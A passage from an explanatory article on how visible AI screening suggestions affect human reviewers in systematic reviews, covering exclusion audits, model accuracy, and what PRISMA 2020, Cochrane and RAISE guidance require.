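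The flagged human decisions were therefore right more often than in the animal review, where most were wrong. But Bannach-Brown and colleagues started with the most extreme disagreements among thousands of records, and two corrections are too few to estimate an error rate. The choice of model also matters, since GPT-5 found all the relevant records in the sample, while the cheaper GPT-4o-mini found 93% and tended to apply the rules too rigidly. A model that rejects eligible records for the same reason as a strict screener can't flag those mistakes.

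It also matters who rechecks the flagged exclusions, because a colleague reading the record for the first time has no earlier decision to defend. If the original screener in the 10,000-record example did the rechecking and reversed only 34% of the wrong exclusions, the rate in Berger and colleagues' data on other tasks, the review would miss about 19 studies instead of six.

### Why an audit of exclusions can only put records back

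DistillerSR has a built-in check of this kind. According to Hamel and colleagues, its audit scores the records people have excluded and lists those scoring above 0.85 for reviewers to check again. When only one person is screening, they suggest running it regularly, for example once a day.

The audit lists only records already excluded from the review, so it can't remove an included one. If the reviewer puts back a relevant record, that corrects a false exclusion. Putting back an irrelevant one wastes a few minutes on the full text, and leaving a record out changes nothing. All the audit's suggestions are for inclusion, so the only errors a reviewer can add by deferring to them are false inclusions.

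The audit could still do harm indirectly if screeners read less carefully because they expect it to catch their mistakes. It also can't find a false exclusion with a low score. If the running study scores 0.2 and the screener rejects it after seeing that score, the audit skips it because of the same score. Deference to visible suggestions mostly causes false exclusions of this kind, so an audit that uses the same predictions is a poor remedy for it. The audit works better when screeners couldn't see the scores.

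The DistillerAI study shows how large this gap can be. At a cut-off of 0.5, the software missed 86% of the relevant studies, but at 0.45 it found nearly all of them, so most relevant studies must have scored between 0.45 and 0.5. An audit of those scores with a cut-off of 0.85 would have listed few, if any, of the wrongly excluded studies, and the team might have taken the short list as a sign of few mistakes.

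Checking a random sample of the low-scoring exclusions wouldn't help much either. In the 10,000-record example, the screener and the tool both reject about 6,600 records, and fewer than three of those are relevant. A sample of 500 would most likely contain none of them.

### What the guidance requires

PRISMA 2020 is the standard guideline for reporting systematic reviews. Its companion paper, *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021), asks authors to report how many people screened each record and whether they worked independently, meaning that they "were unaware of each other's decisions". This definition covers other screeners' decisions but not software suggestions, so two screeners who both saw the same software-generated thumbs down on a record could truthfully report that they had worked independently.

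Page and colleagues also ask how automation fitted into the selection process, for example whether software excluded records by itself or double-checked human decisions. Authors who trained a classifier on their own review should name the software and version and describe how they used, trained and validated the classifier. Those who used prioritised screening should name the software and give any rule for stopping early. Page and colleagues don't ask whether screeners could see the predictions.

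In their 2021 guidance, Hamel and colleagues write that telling screeners the records are in order of likely inclusion "might be important", because screeners may otherwise wonder why they are including so many. Knowing the order could also offset the contrast effect, which makes people judge a document more strictly when the documents around it are relevant. But screeners would then also know that the records near the end are unlikely to be relevant, which gives them a reason to defer to the ranking.

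Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence set out their joint position in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025). Under it, review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. People must oversee the AI, and review authors must declare any that "makes or suggests judgements", including judgements about eligibility. A team whose screeners saw labels or scores therefore has to declare the tool. It should also report the tool's version, purpose and limitations, and the evidence that it works. But the statement has no explicit rule on whether screeners may see a suggestion before they decide, or on whether teams must report that they did.

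The four organisations support RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three guidance papers on recommended practice, building and evaluating tools, and choosing and using them. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, report that its developers have updated the papers twice since the summer of 2025. Unlike the template in the joint position, the disclosure template in their slides includes a line for "the degree of human oversight", such as the steps people took to review, verify or override the AI's output. A careful team could explain there when screeners saw the suggestions, but the template has no specific item for this.

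The PRISMA item on study selection doesn't call for teams to hide suggestions or to report that they were visible, and neither does the joint position or the RAISE disclosure template. Readers of a published review often can't tell whether two "independent" screeners had seen the same prediction. One sentence in the methods section would fix this, such as "Both screeners decided before seeing the software's suggestions". An update to US standards for systematic reviews could require such a sentence. The National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026), the April session where Thomas and Hair spoke, was part of that update.

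The guidance relies on human oversight but doesn't protect it from deference. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, applies RAISE to an imaginary review on climate and health. If the tool performs acceptably, it can make the screening decisions, with disagreements flagged and every decision open to audit. Otherwise, it can assist or suggest while the review authors decide. This could put the less accurate tools in the role where their errors can influence people. DistillerAI did little harm in 2019 because the screeners couldn't see its predictions. Flemyng and Lenkewitz do advise teams to consider rejecting a tool if they can't monitor or audit its outputs.

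Cochrane's methods group for rapid reviews comes closest to recommending that screeners consult AI after making their own decision. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025) propose that software could re-examine the abstracts that a single screener has excluded. They also allow AI to "offer an independent suggestion" and acknowledge that human oversight is fallible, but they don't specify that the person should decide first.

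### The case for showing suggestions anyway

NINA's *Guide to Using AI in Literature Searching and Screening for Evidence Syntheses*, written for researchers at the Norwegian Institute for Nature Research, lists speed and consistency among the main attractions of AI in reviews. Visible suggestions can plausibly provide both. SeroTracker's screeners worked much faster with their coloured circles, and a shared label may help two people apply vague criteria in the same way. A lone screener has nobody else to catch a wrong exclusion, so even imperfect suggestions can reduce the number of missed studies.

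Showing screeners the suggestions saves time, and this arrangement takes the least work of any in the table even without counting faster reading. But nearly all of SeroTracker's saving came from rejected abstracts, where a team is least likely to notice its mistakes. A team that normally uses two screeners can save more by letting the software replace the second one and hiding its suggestions from the first. In the example, this cuts the work from 750 hours to 320, though the team misses about eight studies instead of four.

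Consistency is valuable only if the shared answer is right. If a shared label hides screeners' disagreements, the team can't use those disagreements to find unclear criteria or difficult abstracts. Teams can make screeners more consistent without AI suggestions by having them all screen a small batch, compare their decisions and settle the differences, as Hamel and colleagues recommend for the pilot stage.

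A lone screener has the most reason to want help, but the help can come after the decision. Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second "reviewer" to reduce a single screener's risk of missing studies. A later check of exclusions, as the rapid reviews group proposes, lets the screener benefit from correct suggestions to include without seeing suggestions to exclude. Showing only the "include" labels during screening would not do this, because screeners may treat a missing label as a suggestion to exclude.

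A later check means more full texts to read, and some teams don't have time for that. With only 300 hours for the search in the example, a team would have to show the screener the suggestions. The team could still miss about half as many studies as one person working without software, if the tool is as accurate as the team believes and the screener doesn't give the tool's "exclude" labels too much weight.
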